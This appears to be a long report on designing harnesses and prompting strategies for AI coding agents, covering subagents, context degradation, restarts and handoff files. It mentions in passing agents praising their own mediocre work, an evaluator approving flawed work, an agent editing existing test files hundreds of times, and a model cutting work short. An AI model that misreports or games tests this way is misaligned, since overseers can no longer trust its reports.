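The gains were larger on hard ProgramBench tasks, so Lyu and colleagues looked at 16 of these more closely. They suspected that subagents helped mainly by checking more of the program before the run ended. To test this, they gave a single agent one extra sentence of instructions. It said to try every part of the working copy's public interface before writing code, record the exact outputs, and check its own program against them before finishing.

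The effect was large on atlas, a task in which the agent rebuilds a database tool. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the tests for $2.20. With subagents it passed 77% for $31, and with the extra sentence it passed 75% for $3.80.

Across all the hard tasks, the benefit of the sentence depended on the model:

| Model | One agent | Gain from subagents | Gain from the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
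| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 points | 6.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 points | 0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 points | −1.5 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol's average gain of 6.7 points came mostly from a few tasks. The sentence added more than 12 points on five tasks, including atlas, but at most about 3 on nine others, and the median gain was only 1.3 points. The sentence is easy to add, but it won't always help as much as it did on atlas.

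In the 17 single-agent runs by GPT-5.6 Sol that the researchers read, the agent always stopped right after a check passed. On a database tool called skeema, its tests had never connected to a database. When the main agent could use subagents on atlas and three other hard tasks, it started 7 to 20 in each run. The subagents wrote none of the final code and only tried out the working copy and reported what it did. The "parallel development" on those tasks was therefore only investigation, which one agent could do much more cheaply.

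GPT-6.1 Sol already works longer before it stops. Working alone on atlas, it passed 88% of the tests, and subagents added only 2 points. On the hard tasks as a whole, it ran fewer comparisons with the extra sentence than without it.

Few projects have a finished program to copy. When the researchers gave the agent a similar instruction on four hard NL2Repo tasks, to check every example in the specification, the scores fell on all four. The invoicing company has no working refund feature to copy either, but its existing application can serve as the reference for the application's public interface. Before changing anything, an agent can record how the application responds to other companies' programs, then compare its responses after each slice.

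Acceptance tests may also make subagents less useful. On one library, a single agent passed 71.5% of the hidden tests in a long run, and agents with subagents passed 82.0%. When the researchers put 93 other tests from the same suite in the workspace, all the runs reached 86% to 87%, with or without subagents. This was only one task with a few runs, but it suggests that someone who has good acceptance tests should give them to the agent before adding subagents.

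### Fresh sessions and modular code

Lyu and colleagues tested whether subagents help for reasons other than extra checking. One possible reason was that each subagent starts with an empty conversation, while a single agent's history keeps growing. The researchers ran three hard tasks for many hours and told the agents to continue whenever they stopped.

They tested this without subagents. They took a single agent's code after 8 to 12 hours, when progress had slowed, and continued from it in two ways. One agent resumed its old session, and the harness compacted the history as usual. The other started from the same code with an empty conversation, and began a new one every three hours.

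The fresh sessions made faster progress in the first hour on all three tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Their lead after that hour was only 0.3 to 0.7 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. The final scores were close in five of the six comparisons.

The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol on delta, a program that shows differences between files. The resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one unfinished item in its notes, and was still passing the same tests six hours later. The fresh agent read the notes and the manual, tried a range of options, and was passing 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. By the time each approach had cost $153 in total, two series of fresh sessions had reached 91.7% and 89.3%. A team of subagents that had worked from the beginning was at 90.1%, and the agent that kept its old conversation was at 82.5%.

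A different explanation seems to fit GPT-5.6 Sol on delta, where fresh sessions didn't close the gap. A team with subagents reached 84.0%, while a single agent that spent the same amount reached 75.2%. The single agent had written all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team had divided its code among 22 files. The more modular code may have been easier to extend, but the researchers didn't test this. On lightningcss, another of the three tasks, the same model also wrote everything in one file when working alone, but it did as well as the team.

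The three tasks weren't a random sample, and most arrangements had only one or two long runs per task. The results are enough to justify starting a new session when an agent keeps reworking the same code, since that takes little effort. They are a weaker reason to use several agents to get tidier code, especially because a user can ask one agent to divide the code into modules.

### When the parts don't fit together

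Parallel work also caused new failures. Lyu and colleagues had one team of agents build an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core, and subagents wrote the nine standard libraries. Two of those libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent was assigned to provide it. Of the 76 tests that the single agent passed and the team failed, 69 depended on that access.

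In another run, a team took over delta from a single agent and inherited one file of 7,455 lines. The main agent merged a subagent's changes into it but left conflict markers in the code, and the program no longer built.

The main agent can also break finished work. On solar, a compiler for the Solidity language, it added an error check that rejected any string followed by a line break, a pattern found in every Solidity import line. The agent then ran 27 checks, but all of them used one-line programs, so it missed the problem. Single agents made this kind of mistake too, but in the long runs the teams broke working code more often, and more of the tests they had passed began to fail.

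Before any subagents start, the main agent should therefore write down the interfaces between the parts and assign each interface to an agent. In the refund feature, these would include the possible states of a refund and the name of the function that pays it. After combining the parts, the main agent should rerun all the checks and try some new inputs.

Two agents should never edit the same file at the same time, which leaves little of the refund feature to divide among several agents. While one agent builds the five slices, a subagent could record how the public interface behaves now or review the finished code against the specification.

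### Planners, evaluators and one feature at a time

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a fixed list of subtasks for much larger jobs. When Anthropic asked Claude to build a copy of the claude.ai website, the agent tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context halfway through a feature. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session sometimes saw that a lot already worked and declared the job finished.

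Anthropic's solution used two kinds of session:

1. An initializer agent turned the short request into a list of features, each with steps for testing it. For the website there were more than 200, and every one started out marked as failing.
2. The initializer also created a start-up script, a progress file and a first commit.
3. Each later session read the progress file and the commit history, worked on the next piece, and left the code in a state that another developer could build on.

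Each new session could see from the list that the work wasn't finished, and could read the progress file instead of guessing what the previous session had done. In a later project, Anthropic also had the agent record failed approaches so that new sessions wouldn't try them again.

In *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), Anthropic describes a version of its harness with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification. A generator builds one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. An evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would and sends the work back if it falls short. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agree on written criteria for completing it. One sprint for a game-making program had 27 criteria for its level editor alone.

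The separate evaluator was necessary because agents tended to praise their own work, even when it was plainly mediocre. The evaluator was also too lenient at first. It would find real problems, decide they didn't matter and approve the work. Anthropic had to compare the evaluator's judgements with a person's and revise its instructions several times.

When building the game maker, a single Claude Opus 4.5 agent produced a program that looked about right at first, but its games didn't respond to the player. The full harness produced playable games but cost more than 20 times as much. The planner had also expanded the request to 16 features, so the two runs weren't attempts at quite the same program.

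Anthropic then removed parts of the harness as its models improved:

| Part of the harness | Problem it addressed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting with an empty context | Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish as its context filled up. | Anthropic dropped it with Opus 4.5. |
| One feature per sprint | Agents lost track of large builds. | Anthropic dropped it with Opus 4.6. |
| Evaluator | Agents overlooked faults in their own work. | With Opus 4.6, it moved from every sprint to the end of the build. |
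| Planner | Agents built too little from a short request. | Anthropic kept it. |

Without sprints, Opus 4.6 worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found important gaps. For example, users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button didn't record anything.

These reports usefully describe what a tool maker tried, but the evidence is a handful of builds that the company judged itself. Anthropic also changed models while simplifying the harness, so it is hard to say how much each part contributed. The general pattern agrees with the results for GPT-6.1 Sol, which needed less help to check its work than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

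A company with a finished refund specification has little use for the planner. The planner mainly made the product more ambitious, and the company has already listed what is out of scope. An independent check at the end is still worthwhile, because an agent can build all five slices and miss a button that does nothing.

When Anthropic first tried to simplify the harness, it removed too much at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which part had mattered. Anthropic then removed one part at a time and checked the effect. A team with its own harness can do the same whenever it changes models, by rerunning a job that already has acceptance tests.

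## Long sessions: what gets lost and when to start afresh

Anthropic's harness for long builds stopped restarting the agent with an empty context once newer models no longer rushed to finish. But Anthropic advises Claude Code users to clear the conversation often, because performance degrades as the context window fills. Both approaches can be sensible, since a session that builds one application from one plan accumulates less irrelevant context than a session of assorted requests.

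### How a session goes bad

Suppose a developer has worked on refunds in one session since the morning. By late afternoon, the history contains:

- thousands of lines of files and test output, most of which no longer matter
- two failed attempts to prevent double payments, along with the agent's mistaken explanations of the problem
- the instruction to use only the fake mail server, now hundreds of messages back
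- the 30-day refund limit, and a later message that changes it to 60 days.

The harness sends all of this to the model with every request, and nothing in the history marks which parts still apply.

Agents seem to follow early instructions less reliably as a session goes on. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), each additional function an agent wrote in a session was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of following a given instruction. The decline wasn't steady, and agents still complied 55% of the time after their first lapse, so they hadn't lost the instruction altogether. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness whose agents stopped too early or explored in circles in sessions of more than 30 tool calls. Its developers fixed both problems by inserting short reminders when each was relevant.

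### Forty issues in one session

The most informative measurement on code comes from *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026). Agents attempted 420 issues from SWE-Bench Pro in two ways: each issue in its own session, and up to 40 issues from the same project one after another in a single session. Before each issue, the harness set the project's code to the correct starting state, so an agent's earlier mistakes stayed in the conversation but not in the code.

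The harness summarised the older history whenever the 200,000-token window was nearly full, typically seven times per project. With a million-token window, it kept almost all of the history, up to about 900,000 tokens.

| Model | Solved in separate sessions | Change in one session, 200,000-token window | Change in one session, million-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0% | −0.8 points | −7.1 points |
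| GPT-5.4 | 53.8% | −0.2 points | −4.3 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.4% | −6.1 points | −15.1 points |

Two of the three models worked through dozens of issues with almost no drop in performance on average, as long as the harness compacted the history. All three did worse when given nearly all of the history.

The models were less consistent with the smaller window, which the averages don't show. The share of issues that GPT-5.4 solved in all three runs fell from 44.5% to 36.9%, although its average hardly changed. The same share fell by 4 points for Opus 4.6 and by 10.7 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

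In the shared session, the agents also looked at 24% to 32% fewer files per issue and started editing sooner. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could do this safely because they had learned the project's layout from earlier issues. But DeepSeek V4 Pro made broad, poorly aimed edits and changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 in separate sessions.

Froger and colleagues ran a similar test with office-assistant tasks and saw how an old assumption can persist. One agent wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Runs whose scripts had a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

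### Mistakes that stay in the code

In ordinary work, the code carries over from one request to the next, as well as the conversation. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of each with 304 related bugs, arranged mostly in sequences of three. Agents fixed 36.5% of the bugs when each got a fresh conversation and 36.9% when the conversation continued. That is almost no difference, though GPT-5.5 gained about 5 points when the conversation continued. When the developers' own fixes replaced the agents' earlier ones, the agents fixed 58.9%, so faults in the carried-over code lowered the rate by about 22 points.

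Cuadron and Gupta found the same kind of damage in sequences of 20 requests. Each request started a fresh conversation, but requests that began with broken code failed about twice as often as those that began with clean code. Telling the agent once that verification had failed and giving it one chance to repair the code raised the share of sequences that ended with everything working from 51% to 59%.

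A developer who clears the conversation should therefore check the code first. *ReTerm* (2026) includes a checklist for an agent that takes over from a failed attempt. The agent must decide whether to keep, repair, isolate or discard each thing the attempt left behind. The checklist also requires a new test based on the original task, because the old tests may contain the same mistake as the code.

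### Length, irrelevant material and position

A longer history usually contains more irrelevant material and moves early instructions further from the end. It also tends to come from a harder job. Froger and colleagues' results combine these effects, and other studies only partly separate them.

Long inputs seem to do some harm by themselves. *CORVUS* (2026) cites work in which longer inputs lowered performance even when the model retrieved the necessary information perfectly. The effect depends on the task. In *ATLAS* (2026), several models lost more than 40% of their score for finding facts or answering questions when the test range grew from 128,000 tokens to a million. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for finding facts fell from 85.0 to 49.7, but it still scored 98.3 for learning from examples in the input.

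*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test of nine models on eight kinds of long-code task, in which performance dropped substantially beyond 32,000 tokens. The paper defines effective context length as the largest input at which a model still meets a chosen standard of reliability on a particular kind of work. A model that can find one fact in 128,000 tokens may still have a much shorter effective length for a change that depends on several files. Measuring this requires several runs at each length, because a single run can't distinguish the effect of length from ordinary variation.

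Irrelevant material affects some models more than others. *RepoReasoner* (2026) had models predict a program's output with either 10,000 or 30,000 tokens of retrieved code, some of it possibly irrelevant. With 30,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 Mini did slightly better, while Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B's score fell from 40.4% to 37.8%. The extra code could help as well as distract, so these results show the net effect.

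*CORVUS* cites the well-known finding that models often underuse information in the middle of a long input. That could explain why the reminders worked, since each one repeated an instruction near the end of the history. But the developers reported no comparison that would separate the effect of position from that of repetition.

The number of dependent steps matters too. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), agents did worse on coding tasks that required more dependent repairs, even among runs with similar context lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) varied the number of steps and the length of the history separately, using small synthetic tasks such as tracking account balances. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% with the full history and about 50% with a shortened one.

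Mittal's experiment shows that cutting history carelessly can make things worse, at least for the older models in the study. It doesn't establish Mittal's conclusion that the number of steps, rather than length, causes the decline, because shortening the history may also have removed information the model needed.

### What million-token windows have changed

Every model in Froger and colleagues' test did better with a smaller context window and summaries, so having a large window isn't a reason to fill it. Current models may lose less. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 retains instructions well over runs lasting several days, but this is the company's description of its own product and gives no figures by run length.

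Some developers use a fixed threshold. Code with Andrea, a programming site, puts the "smart zone" at roughly the first 100,000 tokens. This threshold is harmless as a reminder to check on a session, but the measurements don't show a sharp drop in scores there. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 regularly worked beyond 100,000 tokens in the smaller window and kept their average scores.

### When requirements change along the way

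The refund session's history contains both the 30-day limit and the 60-day limit. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *SpecPath* whether such a history misleads agents. They took five tasks from changes to open-source Python projects and, for each task, wrote several message histories that end in the same requirements. In one task, a program must report an error when a required secret (such as a password) is missing, but return a default value when an optional one is missing. In one history the user states both rules directly, while in another the user first asks for the old behaviour and then replaces it.

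Seven models ran in two harnesses, making 14 agent configurations, and each configuration attempted every history three times. In every run, the agent saw the complete history before starting and worked on a fresh copy of the project. Wu and colleagues then grouped the runs into sets with the same task, model, harness and repeat number, with one run for each of the five main histories. The agent succeeded with the direct statement in 100 complete sets.

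| How the agent received the requirements | Average success | Failures in those 100 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Stated once, directly | 78.8% | None, by selection |
| Stated, then repeated | 75.8% | 19 |
| Split across messages | 77.7% | 11 |
| An old rule, then its replacement | 81.1% | 8 |
| A temporary rule, then its cancellation | 80.3% | 13 |

The four indirect histories averaged 78.7%, almost the same as the direct statement, but the agent failed with at least one of them in 35 of the 100 sets.

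The figure of 35 sounds alarming, but ordinary variation between runs could produce it. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time whenever it repeats the same task with the same wording. In four more runs, it would fail at least once with probability

$$1-0.9^4 \approx 34\%$$

The actual runs with indirect histories in these sets failed 51 times in 400, a success rate of about 87%. Showing that the history matters would require knowing how often the same agents fail when they get the direct statement again.

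Two control conditions come close to providing that baseline. Rewording the direct statement changed average success by −3.1 points, and adding neutral messages changed it by −4.0 points. Both 95% intervals include zero. But these are differences between averages, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't serve as a baseline for the 35 sets. It would have been more useful to count how many of the sets also failed with the reworded statement.

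Replaced requirements don't seem to explain the failures either. Failures were most common with plain repetition, which revises nothing, and least common with explicit replacement. Some runs failed only because they were slow. When Wu and colleagues doubled the time limit for 41 runs that had timed out, 26 of the 32 they could score succeeded.

*SpecPath* shows that one success with a clean prompt doesn't prove an agent reliable, but it provides little evidence that a superseded rule in the conversation does harm by itself. In the refund session, the old limit is probably more dangerous in the code and tests than in the conversation. *SpecPath* didn't test this, because its agents hadn't written any code when the rule changed.

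### Continue, rewind, compact, delegate or clear

A user with a long session has five options:

| Option | What the agent can still see | When to choose it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Everything | The next request uses the same files and decisions, and the tests pass. | Old assumptions go unchecked. |
| Rewind | Everything before a chosen message | The session went well until one wrong turn. | The agent forgets what the failed attempt revealed, and may repeat it. |
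| Compact | A summary, usually with recent messages | The work is on course, but the window is filling up. | The summary leaves out a constraint. |
| Send exploration to a subagent | The subagent's report | Answering one question means reading many files. | The report leaves out a detail that matters later. |
| Clear, then restart from a file | The file, the code and any standing instructions | The next task is unrelated, or the session keeps going wrong. | Anything that nobody wrote down is lost. |

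In Claude Code, `/rewind` can restore the conversation, the code or both. Rewinding alone may not help much. *PAUSE* (2026) returned failed runs to the point just before their first edit and let them continue without guidance, and only 9 of 223 then succeeded. After rewinding, the user should tell the agent what the failed attempt revealed, such as "The payment provider retries requests by itself."

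The `/compact` command accepts instructions about what to keep, for example `/compact Keep the refund rules and the names of failing tests`. A user can also use the rewind menu to summarise only the messages before or after a chosen point. Automatic compaction can start at any time, so Anthropic suggests putting a permanent instruction in CLAUDE.md, such as one to always preserve the list of changed files and the test commands.

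Old tool output is usually the safest thing to remove, because the agent can read a file or run a test again. *Context Has a Price* (2026) cites a finding that hiding old tool output works as well for coding agents as having a model summarise the history. But removing too much can make agents less successful. In *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026), agents solved substantially fewer issues when the harness kept only the latest step in full, and fewer still when it kept none. On the office-assistant tasks, Froger and colleagues found that shrinking the context window to 32,000 tokens lowered success by 2 to 12 points, even when each task had its own session.

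*ChainSWE* is less clear on whether summaries are worse than the full history. When the conversation continued from bug to bug, agents fixed an average of 39.5% of bugs with the full history and 38.6% with summaries. Jin and colleagues conclude that summaries are worse because agents with summaries lost more when they had to build on their own earlier fixes, but that comparison comes from runs that started a fresh conversation for each bug. Subagents did badly in the same study, but their job was to view and edit files for the main agent, so the result is weak evidence about using one to explore.

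A quick side question doesn't need any of these. Claude Code's `/btw` command answers it without adding the answer to the history.

### The two-corrections rule

Anthropic's documentation recommends that after two failed corrections on the same issue, you clear the conversation and write a better first prompt that includes what you have learned. According to the documentation, a clean session with a better prompt "almost always" beats a long one full of corrections.

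No published experiment appears to have tested this rule directly. A direct test would take sessions in which a person had corrected the agent twice, then compare continuing with restarting from an improved prompt. The closest experiments give the rule little support.

In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retried 181 failed repairs of Python bugs with GPT-5.4 mini. Every retry began with the original code. The success rate was 29.8% without any record of the failure, 39.2% when the agent saw a shortened transcript of the failed attempt, and 37.2% when it saw a lesson the model had written about that attempt. Neither gain was statistically significant, but seeing a record of the failure evidently didn't make the retries less successful.

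Seeing the transcript may also have had a drawback. Among successful retries, 11 of the 71 that had seen the transcript failed other tests in the project, compared with 3 of the 54 that had no record and 3 of the 67 that had the lesson. An agent that sees which tests failed may focus too narrowly on those tests. The numbers are small, and attempts lasted at most eight responses, so the transcripts were much shorter than those from an afternoon's session.

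*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) tested a restart that kept the code. When an agent made three invalid tool requests in a row, the harness discarded the conversation and started a new one with the original issue and a list of the changes so far. The agent succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts with restarts and 1 of 20 without, and the runs with restarts cost 56.7% more. The tasks were nearly hopeless either way, so this shows only that a fresh conversation can't fix every failure.

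They also used recorded runs to simulate full restarts after 16 of 30 model calls. The restarts raised success by about 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna but lowered it by 42 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which often needed more than 16 calls to finish. A fixed cutoff that suits one model can therefore be very bad for another.

Jain and Vedam also derive a formula for what a restart rule gains. Let $q$ be the chance that a session would succeed if it continued, and $p$ the chance that a clean restart would succeed with the time or money left. Let $\tau$ be the share of failing sessions that the rule stops, and $\phi$ the share of sessions it stops that would otherwise have succeeded, out of all that would have succeeded. The change in the success rate is

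$$G=(1-q)\,\tau\,p-q\,\phi\,(1-p)$$

Suppose half of all sessions would succeed, and the rule stops 90% of those that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed. Then $G=0.5p-0.05$. With the same accuracy at spotting bad sessions, the rule lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if restarts never succeed and raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time.

By this reasoning, the better prompt is probably the more important half of Anthropic's advice. A new prompt raises $p$ if it includes something the developer has learned, such as that the payment provider retries requests by itself. Clearing the conversation and retyping the original request leaves $p$ roughly what it was on the first attempt.

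Stopping the corrections has more support. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that once an agent had settled on a wrong diagnosis, further repairs rarely helped, and only 18% of failed runs ended soon after they had become unrecoverable. The fresh sessions described in the previous section also helped one agent that had spent hours on the same code. Two failed corrections is a reasonable point to question the diagnosis, but that number is a rule of thumb.

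### A handoff file for refunds

How well a restart works depends on the handoff file that the new session starts from. This file should contain the current requirements, the decisions made so far and the reasons for them, the state of the tests, and the next step. It should leave out cancelled requirements so that the agent doesn't have to work out which version is current.

Here is one for the refund job after the company changed the limit from 30 to 60 days. The agent has built approval, partial refunds and the time limit. Its two attempts to prevent double payments failed, and it hasn't started on the log.

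```markdown
# Refunds: handoff

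## Current requirements
1. Staff can refund part of a payment. Refunds never add up to
   more than the customer paid.
2. Amounts are whole numbers of the currency's smallest unit.
3. The application refuses requests made more than 60 days after
   payment. Example: payment at noon on 1 June, deadline at noon
   on 31 July.
4. Support staff request refunds. A manager approves them.
5. The log records every refund and every refused attempt, with
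   the person, time and amount. Nobody can edit it.
6. Requests with the same request_id pay only once.
7. Existing public addresses keep their fields and types.
8. Use only the fake payment provider and the fake mail server.

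## Decisions and reasons
- The 60 days run from the payment, not the invoice, because some
  customers pay months late.
- Managers can't approve their own requests, to prevent fraud.
- Refunds awaiting approval count towards the limit in rule 1.
  Otherwise two pending refunds could exceed the payment.
- Don't lock the whole payments table to prevent double payments.
  We tried it, and unrelated payments timed out.
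- Disabling the button after one click isn't enough. We tried it,
  but the payment provider also retries requests by itself.

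## State of the tests
- Last commit with all finished parts working: 4f2a91c (old limit).
- The finance manager has updated the deadline test to 60 days.
  It fails because billing/refunds.py still uses 30.
- The tests for double payments and the log also fail.
- The public interface tests pass.

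## Next step
Change the limit in billing/refunds.py to 60 days and run
make check-refunds. When the deadline test passes, commit,
delete the note about 30 days above, and go back to rule 6.
```

The old limit appears only once, as an error to fix in the code, and the agent deletes that note after fixing it. The specification in the repository needs the same correction before the new session starts, or the agent will again find two limits, this time in two files.

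The agent can draft this file before the user clears the conversation, while it still has the details. The user should then check the requirements and reasons, because a mistake in the file will look like a settled decision to the agent in the next session. For notes that agents keep over many sessions, Anthropic recommends recording confirmed approaches as well as corrections, updating an existing note instead of adding a second one, and deleting notes that prove wrong.

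Wu and colleagues propose something similar, a "contract ledger" that lists each requirement with its scope and marks it as active, superseded or cancelled. They haven't tested whether it helps. A ledger that keeps cancelled entries would suit a team that needs a decision's history, but the agent building the feature needs only the active entries.

### What a restart costs

In a new session, the agent has to learn the project again. Froger and colleagues saw part of this extra work when the harness summarised the history. Just before a summary, DeepSeek V4 Pro used 29% as many output tokens per issue as it did in separate sessions, and just afterwards it used 46%. The extra work didn't measurably change how many issues it solved. But keeping the history also costs money. In *ChainSWE*, carrying the full conversation from bug to bug raised Claude Opus 4.5's cost per sequence from $1.50 to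 $3.10.

When a session ends, losing the reasons behind decisions can do more damage than losing knowledge of the code. For example, an agent can find a payments table again in a minute, but if the finished code doesn't show why the team decided against locking it, an agent in a new session may well try to lock it. Claude Code saves old conversations, so a user who remembers that there was a reason can still look it up by reopening the conversation with `claude --resume`.

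A missing constraint is harder to notice. If a summary or handoff file leaves out the fake mail server, the agent in the new session has no reason to ask about it, and the mistake may go unnoticed until a customer receives an email. The standing instructions and isolated test environment recommended earlier protect against this because neither depends on a summary.

Sometimes the agent itself proposes a restart. Anthropic has occasionally seen Claude Fable 5 do this in very long sessions, or offer to write a summary for a successor, or cut its work short. This happens most often when the harness shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens, so Anthropic advises developers not to show one. If the harness has to show the count, Anthropic suggests also telling the model that it has ample context left and should continue. That is safe only if it's true or if the harness compacts the history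 automatically. A user who gets such a suggestion can check the tests and the last few changes and, if the work is still on course, tell the agent to carry on.

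## What developers and tool makers report about step size

Much of the advice on how much work to give an agent at a time comes from developers and tool makers describing their own work. Their accounts often conflict, even when they use the same model. Some conflict because they were building different things, and others because they disagree about what agents can do.

### Reviewing piece by piece

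When Claude Code came out in February 2025, Cat Wu of Anthropic's Claude Code team checked its work in very small pieces. Wu told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, about monitoring everything it tried to do, reading every permission request carefully, and often refusing and asking whether it had checked a particular file. By July 2026, the team could build many features from a single prompt with Claude Fable 5.

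The team still reviews its most important code piece by piece. Each critical part of Claude Code has an owner, who reads every change to it and must approve it. An automated reviewer also checks every change, and for the outer layers of the product it is increasingly the only reviewer. The team took more than six months to get there:

1. At first, people reviewed every change.
2. When the automated reviewer was catching every issue in changes to certain files, people stopped reviewing those files.
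3. After an incident, the team found the changes that had caused it, improved the automated reviewer, and added those changes to its tests.

"Every issue" can only mean every issue that somebody found. The approach is still more careful than trusting a new model, because the team relaxed its reviews one area at a time and had a record to justify each step. The invoicing company could likewise have someone read every change to `billing/refunds.py`, but rely on automated review for the layout of the refund screen once automated review had a good record there.

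### One prompt per task

*No agents, no plan, ship it*, a developer's blog post about Claude Code, argues for single prompts. The developer sees their own attention as the bottleneck, so they aim to intervene at most once after sending the prompt, which rules out plan mode and teams of agents. In their experience, tasks tend either to work quickly or to go badly wrong, and the failures take up far too much time.

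The developer therefore spends time on changes that help the agent get future tasks right the first time, such as better templates and examples. If an attempt goes wrong, the developer may throw it away and start again, usually with a smaller prompt.

Some rough numbers show when this pays off. Let $s$ be the chance that a single prompt works, $a$ the attention the task needs if it does, and $b$ the attention it needs if it doesn't. On average, the task takes

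$$s\,a+(1-s)\,b$$

Suppose a success takes 5 minutes of attention and a failure takes 60. The average is 21.5 minutes at a 70% success rate and 10.5 at 90%, so improving the repository could halve the attention each task needs. Throwing away failures could save even more. If the developer can recognise a failure within 5 minutes, and every new attempt has the same 70% chance of success, the average falls to about 7 minutes.

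Suppose the developer could instead build the same feature in five slices and spend 5 minutes reviewing each, or 25 minutes in all. The single prompt then takes less attention if it works more than 64% of the time. But a whole feature usually takes longer to review than one slice, and if that review takes 20 minutes, the single prompt has to work more than 88% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the developer notices failures, which is unlikely with a mistake such as the wrong refund limit.

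The post recommends single prompts only for some tasks. When the developer is still working out what to build, it recommends staying in conversation with the agent. For large or unwieldy tasks, the developer may go back to a plan or write the code by hand. The ideal task fits comfortably within the agent's abilities and context window, so the method is closer to working in small steps than to describing a whole project in one prompt. The main difference from working in small steps is that the developer doesn't supervise the agent during the task.

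### Finding the unknowns first

In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, also of the Claude Code team, describes mixing small and large steps. Shihipar says Fable is the first model where the quality of the work depends mainly on how well the user can clarify what is unknown. Claude follows instructions that are too specific even when it should change course, and when instructions are too vague, it uses industry practices that may not suit the project.

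Shihipar sorts what a user knows and doesn't know into four kinds. Here is how they might apply to refunds:

| Kind | Example from the refund job | How to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Something the user knows and has written down | Refunds stop 30 days after payment. | Put it in the specification. |
| A question the user knows is open | May managers approve their own requests? | Settle it before building that part. |
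| Something so obvious that the user never wrote it down | Support staff need to see earlier refunds before they enter a new one. | Show them a rough screen and see what they object to. |
| Something the user hasn't considered at all | The payment provider retries requests by itself. | Ask the agent to search the code for problems the user may not know about. |

Shihipar calls the search in the last row a "blind spot pass". It works better if the user tells the agent how well they know the code. The next steps are prototypes, an interview of the kind described earlier, and a plan that starts with the decisions the user is most likely to change. If the user can't easily describe the behaviour they want, Shihipar suggests pointing the agent to existing code that does something similar, even in another programming language.

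The build can then be one large assignment in a new session that starts from the specification and the prototype. The agent keeps a file of implementation notes. If an unexpected problem forces it to depart from the plan, it chooses the conservative option, records the change and continues. Afterwards, Shihipar has Claude write a report on the changes and a quiz about them, and merges the code only after getting a perfect score on the quiz.

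The quiz checks whether the user understands the change, which a passing test suite doesn't show. But Claude writes the report and the questions, so both can repeat its wrong guesses, as can the tests it writes.

### Handing over a whole project

Developers came to opposite conclusions about GPT-6 Astra within days of its release in September 2026. Latent Space (2026), a publication that covers AI engineering, had early access to the model and reported on more than 20 billion tokens of use in *GPT-6 Astra*. It found that Astra could deploy and debug entire systems in one attempt and keep a single thread coherent over billions of tokens.

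The developer Armin Ronacher gave Astra a weekend to build a version of Python with two additions, virtual threads and lexical scoping. The model decided how to organise the work, kept its own notes and started subagents. Ronacher (2026) writes in *Astra for Coding* that it ran for 35 hours, used about 4 billion tokens and delivered nothing of value. He still considers the model very impressive, but doesn't know how to use it for real software engineering.

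The tasks may explain part of the difference. Latent Space used Astra for jobs such as training models and reading logs, where an agent can often measure whether it is succeeding. Changing a programming language involves many design decisions that no test can settle. Neither report compares a whole-project run with the same work done in smaller steps, so Ronacher's result doesn't show that smaller steps would have succeeded.

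Matt Shumer, who writes a newsletter about AI, gives agents both small and large assignments. In *My GPT-6 Astra Review*, Shumer (2026) reports generally just asking for what is needed in everyday work. For very ambitious projects, Shumer uses a setup called the Manager Loop. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026) describes how Shumer used it to build a model of Manhattan in a game engine over a week. One agent divides the job into stages and gives them to a second agent one at a time, without revealing the later ones. The second agent had as many as 96 subagents working at once.

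The second agent knows as little about later stages as the agents in the staged experiments did. But the manager knows the whole goal, so it can mention a later requirement when it affects the current stage. In the refund example, the manager would have to include the approval rule in the first slice. Shumer also found that the model finished each stage and moved on when told to make it "excellent", but got stuck on details when told to make it "perfect".

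### How official advice changed

In 2025, Anthropic praised Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making steady progress on a few things at a time, and in its guide advised developers to ask explicitly for incremental work. In 2026, it advised users of Claude Fable 5 to start with a harder task than they would have given earlier models, and to let the model scope it, ask questions and carry it out. Anthropic reported that early testers had built, in a single pass, systems that previously took days of iteration.

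Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still gives the older advice to work incrementally and applies it to the company's latest models in general. This is compatible with the newer advice if the user assigns a large job and the agent divides it up. The Fable 5 guide also suggests that the agent check its work against the specification at regular intervals, using subagents that haven't seen the earlier conversation. The agent then still works in small steps but does more of the checking between them.

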